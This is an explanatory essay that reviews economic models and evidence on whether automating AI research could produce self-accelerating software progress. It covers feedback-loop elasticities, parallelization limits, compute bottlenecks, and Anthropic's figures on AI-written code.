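Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use a toy model to show why an intelligence explosion isn't certain once machines can do the designing, contrary to Good's view. In the model, AI does all the research and the number of chips never changes. Each AI researcher writes one paper a month. After enough papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run twice as many researchers. But each doubling takes more papers than the last, because researchers find the easiest ideas first.

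| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, if the number triples each time | Time taken | Papers needed, if it rises by half each time | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

Even after AI has fully automated the research, progress can slow down. The number of researchers doubles at each step, so progress accelerates if the work needed for the next step less than doubles, and slows down if it more than doubles.

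Progress can slow down and still be very fast at first. In another of Eth and Davidson's examples, the software doubles within a month of full automation, and each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last. The software improves about thirtyfold in just under a year, which they consider roughly comparable to today's yearly progress from software and hardware combined.

### How the loop works

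A group of economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR replaces the imaginary papers with quantities that labs could measure. Their main tool is elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. If having 1% more researchers leads to 0.5% more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries with respect to researchers is 0.5. At that elasticity, doubling the number of researchers would raise discoveries by about 41%.

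The loop begins with algorithmic efficiency. How fast researchers improve it depends partly on how far it has already risen, because past progress can help by providing better tools or hinder by using up the easy ideas. If a 1% rise in efficiency increases the flow of new improvements by more than 1%, efficiency grows at a faster percentage rate than before, while a smaller increase in the flow means growth slows. This direct effect can therefore sustain acceleration only if its elasticity exceeds one, and in industries from farming to semiconductors it is well below one.

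AI adds another route. Greater efficiency makes models more capable for the same training compute, and more capable models help to find further improvements. To get the strength of this route, one multiplies the elasticities along it. If 1% more efficiency gives 2% more capability, and 1% more capability gives 0.2% more improvements, the route contributes 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. Acceleration sustains itself when:

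direct effect of efficiency on new improvements + effect through AI capability > 1

If the direct effect is 0.5, a route through AI worth 0.4 isn't enough, but one worth 0.6 is.

Cunningham and colleagues then combine human researchers, experimental compute and the inference compute that runs AI researchers into a single quantity, research effort. This lets them rearrange the condition as a product of three terms:

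return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. It already includes the direct effect, so it is low in a field where ideas quickly become harder to find.

### Putting numbers into the condition

If progress has been steady, the return to research equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year. They take the efficiency figure from a 2024 study of language models and base the effort figure on frontier labs' staff and the world's stock of AI chips, each of which has roughly tripled each year. The return is therefore ln 3 ÷ ln 3, or 1.

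They use the ECI to estimate how capability responds to efficiency, assuming that a gain in efficiency has the same effect on capability as an equal gain in training compute. Across models, a tenfold increase in training compute goes with a rise of about 15 ECI points, so they use a value of 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of training compute.

There is almost no direct evidence on how research effort responds to capability, so they calculate how strong the response would need to be for self-improvement to accelerate. With the other two terms at 1 and 6.5, the response has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by 15%.

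They roughly estimate the real figure by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Early in that period, studies found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. In a 2026 survey for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, or about 9% per point.

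The formula uses logarithmic units, in which 9% is 0.087, so the product is 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56. On these figures, the loop was a little over half as strong as it would need to be to accelerate.

### How far the verdict moves

Each input is uncertain enough to change the result considerably. The table applies the same formula while changing one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Gain needed per ECI point | Estimated gain per ECI point | Product of the three terms |
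|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% | 1.18 |
| Research effort grows tenfold a year | 32% | 9% | 0.27 |
| AI doubled engineers' productivity | 15% | 4% | 0.28 |
| Human labour is a third of research effort | 15% | 3% | 0.19 |
| The fourfold gain all came in the last 8 points | 15% | 19% | 1.13 |

Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows range from threefold a year, for the initial training stage alone, to tenfold for the whole development process. Choosing between them is hard because estimates of training compute for models since 2024 are uncertain. Suppose the best score rises 15 points in a year, which implies ten times the effective compute. That could come from a tenfold gain in efficiency with no extra training compute, or from a threefold gain with a little over three times the compute. The loop would be above the threshold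 only in the first case.

Research effort may also be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave out this increase because they don't know what share of spending the agents represent. If labs now need far more effort for the same rate of progress, the return to research is lower than 1. The tenfold growth in the table is only an illustration.

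The estimate of what AI adds to research is the weakest input. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that the engineers' fourfold figure is too high, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Faster engineers also don't speed up all of research, because experiments still need chips. One 2024 estimate put researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour is also a third of research effort, quadrupling it raises the total by only 59%, or 3% per ECI point. With either correction, the loop would need to be about three and a half to five times stronger to accelerate, which is much closer to Naam's estimate of five to ten times.

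But the 9% is an average, and the condition depends on the value of the latest point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to rise, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the first eight of the 16 points gave no benefit and the last eight gave all of it, each of those last eight was worth 19%, enough to pass the threshold. The calibration is therefore better evidence about the average since early 2025 than about the loop's current strength.

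Even the 6.5 depends on the assumption that better algorithms help equally at every scale of training. Research by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that they help more at larger scales, with efficiency improving about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either compute or efficiency, whichever is smaller. If both are 100, capability is 10,000, and raising efficiency to 1,000 adds nothing until the lab has more compute. If reality were like this, a lab with a fixed number of chips would eventually stop improving, even if AI researchers kept finding better algorithms.

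A less discouraging possible explanation is that labs found methods that suit large training runs because they kept making their runs larger. A lab with fixed compute would have a reason to look for methods that suit smaller runs, as academic researchers already do.

Labs could settle some of this by publishing how fast their efficiency is rising and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and inference. They could also give a newer model to randomly chosen research teams and compare their results with those of other teams. This would directly measure how much a better model increases research output, which is the missing estimate.

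### Gains that stay narrow

A product above one would show that algorithmic efficiency could accelerate by itself, but other abilities might not accelerate with it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help a model improve algorithms from the broad capabilities that matter to the wider economy. Only the narrow ones contribute to self-improvement. AI could therefore improve rapidly at optimising training code and at other work that can be checked automatically, such as mathematics, but only slowly at work that needs judgement.

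The condition for broad capabilities to accelerate has an extra term, which is how fast their benefit from each further gain in efficiency rises or falls. Suppose the direct effect and the narrow loop add up to 1.1, so algorithmic efficiency accelerates. If the benefit to broad capabilities falls by 0.2% for each 1% gain in efficiency, the total for broad capabilities is 0.9, and their growth slows.

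A lab in this position might hold all the records for training efficiency while its products become only gradually more useful to most customers. This gap may not last, because a system built to optimise benchmarks could discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in almost every area.

### Spurts that end

Acceleration can also stop because AI improves only some of the components a model needs. Suppose training involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one. Repeatedly halving the compute that process uses reduces the total from 100 to 75, then to 62.5, then to 56.25, but never below 50. Progress is quick while the improvable process uses much of the compute and then stalls, unless AI learns to improve the other process too.

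Some components are also close to a natural limit. If the low-level programs that run a model on its chips work at 50% efficiency, research can at most double that. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making inference faster, and least where they are hard to check, as in designing a new model architecture. This makes a series of spurts more likely than smooth acceleration.

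METR's tests of agents on the training-speed contest show how such a spurt can end. The agents found cheap improvements early, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and its returns diminished much more slowly. Paying for more inference did not make up for the agents' shortage of new ideas, though a more capable model might get further before levelling off.

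### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a closely related condition by another route. Epidemiologists ask how many new infections each infection causes. Burtsev asks how much further improvement each improvement causes in later development cycles, and calculates a reproduction number:

(potential gain × share that gets through) ÷ rate at which research becomes harder

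The potential gain is how much a better model could raise research productivity if there were no bottlenecks. A lab realizes less of that gain if ideas fail evaluation, wait for human review or never make it into the next model. Suppose the potential gain is 3, the lab realizes half of it, and research becomes harder at a rate of 2. The ratio is then 3 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.75, which is below 1, so the effect of each improvement dies away. If the lab fixes its development process so that it realizes 80% of the gain, the ratio rises to 1.2 and improvements compound, even without a more capable model.

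Extra chips or staff speed up progress in Burtsev's basic model but don't change this number, because the lab also reaches the harder problems sooner. Rapid progress, such as the speed-up METR estimated at Anthropic, therefore doesn't prove that the number is above one. If it is only slightly above one, progress can also look like ordinary growth for a while.

Burtsev pays more attention to delay than Cunningham and colleagues do. An improvement has to reach a working successor before it can help with more research. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the effect of an improvement can multiply by at most 2.25 in a year, however much research the lab does in between. Eth and Davidson think labs could shorten the cycle. If the first training run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, an endless series of runs takes only 20 months in total.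 But the lab would have to use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run instead of training a better model.

Burtsev also expects each period of compounding to end as the approach behind it reaches its limits, though a breakthrough could start another. In one scenario, the number rises only slightly above one and soon falls back, but capability stays permanently higher than it would otherwise have been. Burtsev chose the scenario's numbers for illustration, so they don't show whether any real lab's number is above one.

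Several labs can reach the threshold for acceleration together when none could alone. Suppose one unit of improvement at a lab leads to 0.8 units at that lab in the next cycle and 0.3 units at a rival. In isolation, each lab's improvements would shrink every cycle. If both labs make a one-unit improvement and learn from each other, each gets 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 units in the next cycle, so the industry accelerates but neither lab gains on the other.

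The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues has a weakness, because it combines efficiency gains from across the industry with a survey of one company's engineers. If labs learn a lot from each other, a single lab's return on its own research is lower than the industry-wide figure.

### Why Eth and Davidson's estimates are more favourable

Eth and Davidson measure the return to software research, r, as the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. When r is above one, each doubling of software comes sooner than the last, as in the favourable half of the toy model. They collect historical estimates of r of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

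For AI software as a whole, they suggest an r of 1 to 4, because efficiency figures don't include new abilities or improvements made after the main training run. They then lower the range to 0.5 to 2, since a fixed number of chips would limit experiments. If AI did all the research and hardware stayed constant, they estimate a 30% to 60% chance of self-sustaining acceleration. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) puts r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and the chance of acceleration at about 60%.

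The main difference from the calibrated 0.56 is that Davidson and Houlden assume research labour grows in proportion to software after full automation. If the software becomes twice as good, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or the same number of proportionally more useful ones. Cunningham and colleagues instead estimate how research responded to better AI while people still did much of the work. In their calibration, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by about 0.56%. If it raised effort by 1%, the product would be exactly one, the threshold between slowing down and accelerating.

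Both estimates can therefore be right if the loop is too weak today but becomes strong enough once AI does all the research. Nobody has observed a fully automated lab, so the assumption of proportional growth remains untested. Most of the historical figures also measure how efficiently labs can train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers depends on how efficiently labs can run one. Eth and Davidson argue that training and running efficiency improve at similar rates. In image recognition, the compute needed to train a system halved every 16 months, and the compute needed to run one halved every 15.

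Research effort also grows more slowly than labour if the compute for experiments stays fixed. If labour accounts for half of research effort, doubling labour raises the total by only 41%, and the product falls from 1 to 0.5. Davidson and Houlden allow for this limit, but their median is still above one because they estimate a higher return to research and expect AI researchers to become smarter as well as more numerous.

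## Two limits on automated research: dividing the work and computing power for experiments

Standard models of self-sustaining acceleration, such as Eth and Davidson's, set no limit on how many AI researchers can work usefully at the same time. Their results also depend on how much those researchers can achieve without more chips for experiments.

### Can a lab use a million researchers at once?

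Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that there is a limit to how many researchers any lab can use at once. A factory that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least make twice as much of everything, but a lab that doubles its researchers may not make twice as much progress, because a second copy of a discovery is worth almost nothing. More researchers speed up progress only if the lab can give them different useful tasks, have them work at the same time and combine what they find.

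Some of the work also has to happen in order. Trammell imagines engineers trying to speed up production at a robot factory. However many join the project, they won't have doubled productivity ten minutes later, because they have to find, build and test improvements, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them run many tests at once. The limit on how much extra engineers can speed up the work can therefore rise, but only as their tools improve.

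Trammell calls whatever raises the ceiling "parallelization technology". One example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many agents on one project. In his model, the scarcer of two quantities sets the pace:

effective research input = the smaller of (input available, input the lab can use in parallel)

If a lab has a million AI researchers but can coordinate only 10,000 of them, it progresses as if it had 10,000. Trammell thinks researchers have usually been scarcer than ways to organise them, so economists could leave the limit on coordination out of their models without much error. Automation could make ways to organise researchers scarcer than the researchers themselves.

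Some steps in AI research have to happen in order, including training runs. A training run is a long chain of calculations, many of which need the result of an earlier one. With more chips, a lab can do more runs at once, but each run gets shorter only if the technology improves, for instance through faster chips. The researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and spread out across promising directions.

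A lab can't escape this by trying everything at once. Trammell calculates that a model with 10 trillion parameters, each a single bit, has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. Storing them all would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. This rules out exhaustive search but is little help in estimating how much of an ordinary research programme can run in parallel.

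### A project with an indivisible tenth

Suppose a project would take one agent 100 days, and 10 of those days consist of steps that must happen in order. Ten agents that divide the other 90 days evenly finish in 10 + 9 = 19 days, 5.3 times as fast as one agent. A hundred agents take 10.9 days, 9.2 times as fast as one. The project takes at least 10 days however many agents work on it, so the speed-up never exceeds tenfold.

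Computer engineers call this relation Amdahl's law, and Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to scientific progress. For an indivisible share s and N agents:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)

| Agents | 10% indivisible | 5% indivisible | 1% indivisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 50.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 19.6 | 91.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 100.0 |

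Suppose a project would take one agent 100 days, and a tenth of the work can't be divided. Using a million agents instead of 100 would save less than a day. If only 1% of the work were indivisible, 100 agents could finish in about two days. Beyond a certain size, a lab gains much more from better ways to divide the work than from more agents.

The formula is a best case, because it leaves out the time agents spend communicating. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training agents with collective rewards, includes this time. Suppose each agent spends 1% of its time on every colleague it deals with. If everyone deals with everyone, a team of 51 spends half its time communicating and does the work of about 25 agents. No team size does more under this arrangement, and at 101 agents nobody has any time left to work. In a hierarchy, where agents deal only with a manager and their own subordinates, they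 lose about 2% of their time on average, whatever the team's size. But agents may have to wait for information to pass between levels, and too little communication leads to duplicated work and missed errors.

### Trammell's three cases

What happens after a lab automates its research depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

- If the lab's ability to use researchers in parallel grows at least as fast as its research input, the ceiling makes no difference and the standard models' conclusion stands.
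- If that ability grows more slowly than research input but faster than the technology the lab is improving, progress still explodes, but more slowly.
- If it grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating. Algorithmic efficiency might grow eightfold a year instead of fourfold, for example, and then stay at eightfold.

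Past growth rates can't show which case applies, because labs have never had a sudden surplus of researchers. They can still rule out an intelligence explosion, because if algorithms have improved more slowly than research inputs have grown, self-improvement on fixed inputs won't produce one in Trammell's model either. The ceiling can therefore only weaken the argument for an explosion.

### Why AI researchers may be easier to organise

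Trammell argues that automated researchers could outperform an equally large human workforce, partly because new copies can start with the same skills and background knowledge, and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. He therefore expects the switch from human to automated research to bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers a lab can use. After that, further increases would again depend on better parallelization technology, which is a research problem with the same constraints.

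The automated researchers could also improve individually, for example at judging which ideas are worth pursuing. That would speed up research without adding more researchers. Unlike human researchers, they presumably won't leave to start a rival company.

Lack of diversity is a weakness of automated research today because copies of one model tend to share its biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. But developers can alter a neural network far more easily than a human brain, so they may eventually build AI teams with more varied ways of thinking than any human group.

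Results so far support the worry about sameness. METR (2026) compares agents to apple pickers to explain why running an agent twice on the same problem doesn't double the gain. If agents can reach only certain apples, a second agent finds them already picked. Shared context saves a new copy years of training, but it can also make the copy think like all the others. According to *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026), when every agent reads the full history of a search, one attempt's unchecked conclusion reaches all of them and the search narrows too early.

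### Has anyone run the experiment?

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for the same length of time to see where additional agents stop helping, then repeating the test with better coordination tools. Keeping the time fixed matters because improvements get harder to find as work goes on, and a longer run would mix that effect with the effect of crowding.

Trammell suggests running his test on NanoGPT, the training-speed contest that METR used for its expenditure horizons. No published study seems to have done this. METR measured how results changed with spending. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs by 18 models, but it compares models rather than different numbers of agents.

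The closest existing test is in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026). The team, mostly at Meta, ran one, two, four and eight agents, each with its own chip, for 72 hours on 30 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. The agents took promising solutions from a shared pool and modified or combined them. The scores below are average positions on the competitions' leaderboards, where 100 means first place.

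| Time | 1 agent | 4 agents | 8 agents | 8 agents that share nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 41.3 | 56.9 | 59.9 | 54.7 |
| 24 hours | 56.8 | 71.2 | 71.8 | 64.0 |
| 72 hours | 63.5 | 76.5 | 76.0 | 65.2 |

Four agents did much better than one, but eight did no better than four after 72 hours. Eight agents using a newer model reached 83.1, so higher scores were possible in these competitions. Eight agents that shared nothing reached about the same final result as a single agent, faster but with more chips.

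In one comparison, eight agents scored slightly more in 3 hours than one did in 24, although both used 24 chip-hours, and the gap widened to 7.5 points at 144 chip-hours. This is better than Amdahl's law would suggest. The law assumes a fixed amount of work, whereas a search can go in a better or worse direction. A group that starts from several ideas is less likely than a lone agent to get stuck on a mediocre one.

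Hambardzumyan and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts scores from the number of agents and the time. It fits well, but it assumes that the score approaches 100 as the number of agents grows without limit, so it can't show whether scores would level off below 100. The test also doesn't separate the value of extra researchers from that of extra computing power, because each added agent came with a chip for experiments.

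Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, kept total spending equal instead, giving each of four parallel agents a quarter of a single agent's budget. Splitting the budget raised the average score by 21% on a programming contest and by 10% on another optimisation problem, and cut the running time of a piece of low-level code by 14%. Splitting made no difference on the task closest to AI research, which was improving the training of a small language model.

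All these agents slowed down as their history grew. On the programming contest, they went from changing about 100 lines at a time to changing only a few, and they reasoned much less before each change. Tan and colleagues let the four agents see each other's solutions and periodically deleted everything except the best one, so that all four restarted from it. This team beat the independent agents on every task, by 10% on average, and improved the language-model training by about 2%. Each result is an average of only three runs.

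This is some evidence on the second half of Trammell's proposal, since the model and budget stayed the same and only the organisation changed. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) similarly reports that agents with shared experience and specialised roles wrote code for AI chips that ran with 1.9% to 27.5% less delay than code from independent agents. Agents that shared experience without specialised roles did worse than agents that had both in all seven comparisons. Parallelization technology is therefore improving, but nobody has tested whether these methods still work with thousands of agents.

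Work is easiest to divide when the parts barely interact. *Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization* (2026) tested agents on software divided into modules, each with five bugs. With 32 modules, working in parallel cut the estimated time from 15.3 minutes to 4.1, at about twice the input cost. With four modules, the parallel agents were slower than a single agent. When checks took longer, the 32-module speed-up fell from 3.7-fold to 2.4-fold. Training runs are much slower checks, and they also require chips.

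### When researchers wait for chips

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent spent several weeks looking for better model designs. Training runs and waiting for chips took about 90% of that time. An agent that thought infinitely fast but ran the same experiments would have finished only about 10% sooner.

Giving a single agent more chips can help a lot. SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on rented chips, let one agent use a whole cluster to improve a small language model. Claw Times reports that the agent ran about 910 five-minute experiments in eight hours, so at least nine were usually running at once. It reached its best result nine times as fast as a simulated run on one chip. The comparison is weak, because the baseline is simulated and the account comes from the vendor, but such a large speed-up suggests that a lack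 of chips, rather than a lack of ideas, had been limiting the agent.

Experiments are also expensive. In most of METR's NanoGPT runs, they made up 70% to 90% of the cost, although METR thinks its agents ran many experiments inefficiently because they always had 32 Nvidia H100 chips available.

Whether AI researchers could manage with fewer experiments depends on whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes if a lab can make up for a shortage of compute with more thinking, for instance by choosing experiments more carefully, and complements if it needs both, so that a shortage of compute limits its research however many researchers it has.

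Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A value above 1 means substitutes, a value below 1 means complements, and at zero the two are useful only in fixed proportions. If compute K and labour L have equal weight, a standard formula is:

research effort = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Suppose a lab starts with one unit each of labour and compute, then multiplies its labour by 100 without adding compute. If σ is 2, research effort rises about thirtyfold, and adding more labour can keep raising it without limit. If σ is 0.5, effort rises 1.98-fold, and no amount of extra labour can more than double it.

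### Two opposite estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that a lab will use more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute. The size of that increase shows how easily compute replaces labour. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute and the lab uses 2% more compute per employee as a result, σ is 2.

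When they measured compute in operations, σ came out at 2.58, so labour and compute were strong substitutes. When they instead measured it in near-frontier experiments, meaning how many trial runs a lab had enough compute to do at about the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make the two inputs almost perfect complements.

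The estimates differ because models grew so fast. Each operation became much cheaper relative to wages, and labs used far more operations per employee, as if cheap compute were replacing people. But larger models made each near-frontier experiment more expensive relative to wages, and labs still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as if people could not replace those experiments.

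The conclusion about self-improvement depends on which of these measures is used. If σ is above 1, a lab with a fixed number of chips could accelerate as long as ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, research effort hits a limit, and progress could keep accelerating only if better algorithms made further improvements easier to find even without more research effort. Whitfill and Wu consider that condition implausible.

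The data are too poor to decide between them, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Headcounts include sales and operations staff, some wages come from job advertisements and websites such as Glassdoor, and Whitfill and Wu partly guessed which chips each company used.

The biggest weakness is the figure for research compute. Whitfill and Wu took a report that OpenAI's research compute cost a third as much as its training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption. The estimate of −0.10 then depends only on how headcounts changed with wages, compute prices and the size of training runs, so it is not evidence of whether labs ran more or fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that it could be badly wrong.

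The estimate of 2.58 is also uncertain. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, with a margin of error that includes values below 1. It falls to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently, which would make labour and compute mild complements. Whitfill and Wu describe their checks as giving similar results, but these values fall on both sides of 1, the threshold that matters most in their own theory.

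### Where research compute goes

The one-third ratio also conflicts with the estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which implies that everything else took about nine times as much as the final runs, not a third as much. The two figures probably define training differently. Epoch AI excludes preparatory "derisking" runs from its figure for final runs. The reported accounts listed $3 billion for training models and $1 billion for research compute, and Epoch AI finds it unclear how the two differ. The $3 billion may well include many experiments.

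An error in the ratio wouldn't affect σ if it were the same every year, because it would change all the observations by the same proportion. It would affect σ if labs had gradually moved towards more or fewer experiments, and a single year's figure can't show whether they did.

Training took only a tenth of the spending, so finding out what to train costs far more than training it. Epoch AI includes scaling experiments, basic research and the generation of artificial training data in the other nine-tenths, roughly $4.5 billion. That money could have paid for a few enormous trial runs or many thousands of small ones, so the split doesn't show that experiments have to be large.

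### Improvements that appear only at large scale

Whether small trial runs are enough depends partly on the kind of improvement a lab is looking for. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct that gain by removing individual improvements from a small modern model and measuring how much more compute it then needed.

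Most of the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues removed gave less than a twofold gain each. Together they gave less than a tenfold gain, partly because improvements overlap. In one comparison, the separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the combined gain was only 7.9-fold. Even with improvements from other studies, the team could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

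Larger gains came from two changes whose value grows with compute. The first was replacing LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, with transformers, the design behind today's language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The second was correcting how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more training data. Together, the two changes account for 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct at 2023 levels of compute.

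If future breakthroughs are like the transformer, they will be worth most to the labs with the most compute. A lab that tests ideas only on small models might also reject the best ones because their gains look ordinary at that scale.

Gundlach and colleagues trained no model larger than about 29 million parameters, so their figure for 2023 is extrapolated from very small experiments and could be wrong. But if it is right, a lab could have spotted the transformer's growing advantage without a frontier-scale run, by training several small models of different sizes and checking whether the gap widened with size.

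### Can small experiments replace large ones?

In remarks quoted by Fortune (2026), Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, proposes that swarms of agents tune small models and that the lab then tests the most promising ideas at larger and larger scales. Suppose a lab has 1,000 ideas. Testing them all at a thousandth of the frontier scale takes as much compute as one frontier run. Testing the best ten at a tenth of the frontier scale takes the same amount, as does testing the winner at full scale. The whole process takes as much compute as three frontier runs, compared with 1,000 if the lab tested every idea at full scale.

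Some discoveries made in small experiments do carry over to larger models. Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, came out of the NanoGPT contest, and *Aster* (2026) notes that Moonshot used it to train Kimi K2. Other research may not need frontier-scale training. METR expects that labs can cheaply check some improvements to inference and to the later stages of training. By contrast, a lab may have to spend millions of dollars on compute to find out whether a new method for the main training stage works.

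Small experiments can also mislead a whole field. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a rule for dividing compute between model size and data. The rule worked well in the range they had tested but got worse beyond it, and later work traced its errors partly to the small size of their models. The correction that Gundlach and colleagues describe fixed this problem. Some findings from the agent that spent weeks on model designs also failed to carry over from one scale to another, though its developers suspect that their procedure caused some of these failures.

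In Whitfill and Wu's model, learning to extrapolate from small runs gives a lab only a one-time gain. If a lab can learn as much from a run a thousandth the size, it can do a thousand times as many useful experiments. But if its number of researchers keeps growing while its number of chips stays fixed, it will eventually run short of experiments again. To remove the limit, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small runs, so that a thousandth of the scale is enough this year and a ten-thousandth next year. People have done this to some extent by developing scaling laws, but nobody has measured whether AI does it better.

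Small experiments are probably good enough for finding and rejecting most routine improvements, which make up much of a lab's work. They are less reliable for the rare changes that matter most at large scale. A lab is unlikely to risk an expensive final run on an idea it has tested only on tiny models.

### Why experiments favour the firm with the most hardware

If research needs near-frontier experiments, the labs that own or rent the most compute gain the most from self-improvement. Suppose two labs have equally good AI researchers, but one has enough compute for 30 near-frontier experiments a month and the other has enough for 10. If labour can't replace experiments, the first lab learns about three times as much. The second can't catch up by running more AI researchers, because they would only add to the queue of experiments waiting for compute.

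The richer lab benefits only if it uses its chips to run more experiments. If it instead trains a model three times as large, each near-frontier experiment also needs three times as much computing power, and the lab can run no more of them than before.

Smaller experiments don't automatically help the poorer lab. If both labs learn to get the same information from runs a tenth the size, the richer one can run 300 experiments and the poorer one 100, the same ratio as before. The poorer lab catches up only if the richer one runs out of worthwhile experiments or can't coordinate so many at once. If Trammell's ceiling means that neither lab can use more than 80 experiments at a time, running 300 is no better than running 100, and the advantage goes to the lab that organises its researchers better or has faster chips.

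A lab can also buy more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which higher output pays for more research. In its simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years, and bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. Part of that acceleration comes from reinvested output, so a lab on this path would need money for new hardware as well as good algorithms. A lead in AI research would therefore be hard to sustain without a lead in revenue or investment.

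## Evidence on how much AI speeds up the labs' own research

Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much of their own research AI now does. Most of these figures count activity, such as lines of code, hours of agent time or finished tasks. The self-improvement account also requires that this activity make the next model arrive sooner or turn out better.

### Code at Anthropic

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in mid-2026. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, up from the low single digits before Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code.

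The share of code that Claude writes doesn't measure speed, because Claude could write all of it while the company worked at its old pace. Anthropic therefore also measures output. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of that code, the other 20% would be 1.6 times what an engineer produced in 2024, but engineers probably aren't writing more by hand than they did then. The other 20% includes auto-generated files and code that Anthropic's system fails to trace to Claude, so Claude's real share is probably well above 80%.

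Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures quantity rather than quality. Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Without Claude, Anthropic would have left most of those errors alone, so the fixes didn't save it four years of work.

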